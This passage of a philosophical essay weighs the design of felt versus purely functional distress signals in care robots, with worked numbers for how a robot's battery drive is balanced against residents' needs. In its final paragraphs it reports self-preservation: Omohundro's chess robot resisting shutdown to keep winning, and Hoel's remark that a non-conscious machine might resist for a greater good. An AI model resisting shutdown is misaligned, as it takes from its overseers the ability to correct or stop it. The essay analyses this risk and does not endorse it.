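A closer analogue of hunger or pain makes a machine a better judge of what people need, but it can also make the machine more dangerous and more likely to suffer. To match human urgency, the machine's distress has to override its other concerns, including its concern for the person in its care. To match the stakes of human hunger, running out of what it needs has to threaten its existence. Man and Damasio would deliberately build in the craving to go on existing, which Metzinger regards as one of the deepest causes of human suffering and thinks intelligent machines could do without.

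Making the robot stay with a patient carries a similar risk. Designers can stop it from looking away or turning down its own distress, so that it can get relief only by helping. But Metzinger describes suffering as a bad state that a system cannot detach itself from, and *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) likewise predicts suffering when a system can't act on its aversion to the state it is in. If a patient is beyond help, the robot would have no relief, whereas a nurse can go home at the end of her shift. Metzinger adds that companies may find artificial suffering attractive if it motivates a machine reliably, applies to many tasks and cannot be switched off by the machine, which are also the properties a designer would want in a care robot's distress.

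Raising the coupling weight only partly solves this. In the care home with one socket, the robot would leave the socket to the resident's oxygen machine at a weight above about 1.3. If its battery were 0.9 below its set point and could charge to 0.4 below, the weight would have to be almost 1.9, so a weight that works on most days could fail when the battery is very low. A higher weight also causes the robot more distress. With 20 residents who each have a drive of 0.4, a weight of 1.3 adds 10.4 to the robot's drive, over ten times the drive from a battery 1.0 below its set point.

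A cap on the robot's own share of the drive works better. If that share can never exceed 0.1, charging from 0.7 below its set point to 0.2 below is worth only 0.06, and the resident gets the socket even at a weight of 0.5. The drawback is that a robot at 0.9 below that can charge only to 0.4 below gets no immediate reward for doing so. A curve that levels off gradually would leave it some reason to recharge. Capping the residents' share as well would spare the robot more distress, but a cap of 0.1 would make a woman 0.9 below her set point look no worse off than a man 0.4 below his. A robot whose own distress never becomes overwhelming would also have to learn from people what overwhelming distress is like, because its own states would be a poor guide.

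The remaining option is a purely functional signal, a number that guides behaviour without the machine feeling anything. Transfer doesn't need the signal to be felt. Hoel would go further and design AI systems to have as little potential for consciousness as possible. One of his methods is to make them more like a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output and has almost no inner workings for a theory of consciousness to apply to. He argues that a machine with good reason to believe it isn't conscious would have no selfish moral reason to refuse shutdown.

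Giving the machine a purely functional distress signal, without feeling, would deal with suffering better than with self-preservation. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because being shut down would stop it from winning at chess. It needs no feelings or moral justification to do so. Hoel accepts that a machine without consciousness might still resist for the sake of some greater good. A designer also can't be sure that a signal is purely functional just because nobody intended it to be more. If Lewis is right that a state with the whole role of pain is pain, copying more of that role brings the machine closer to being in pain, whatever its makers call the signal. A simple damage count probably avoids this risk, but a robot rewarded only for keeping that count low gains nothing by fetching morphine for someone in pain.
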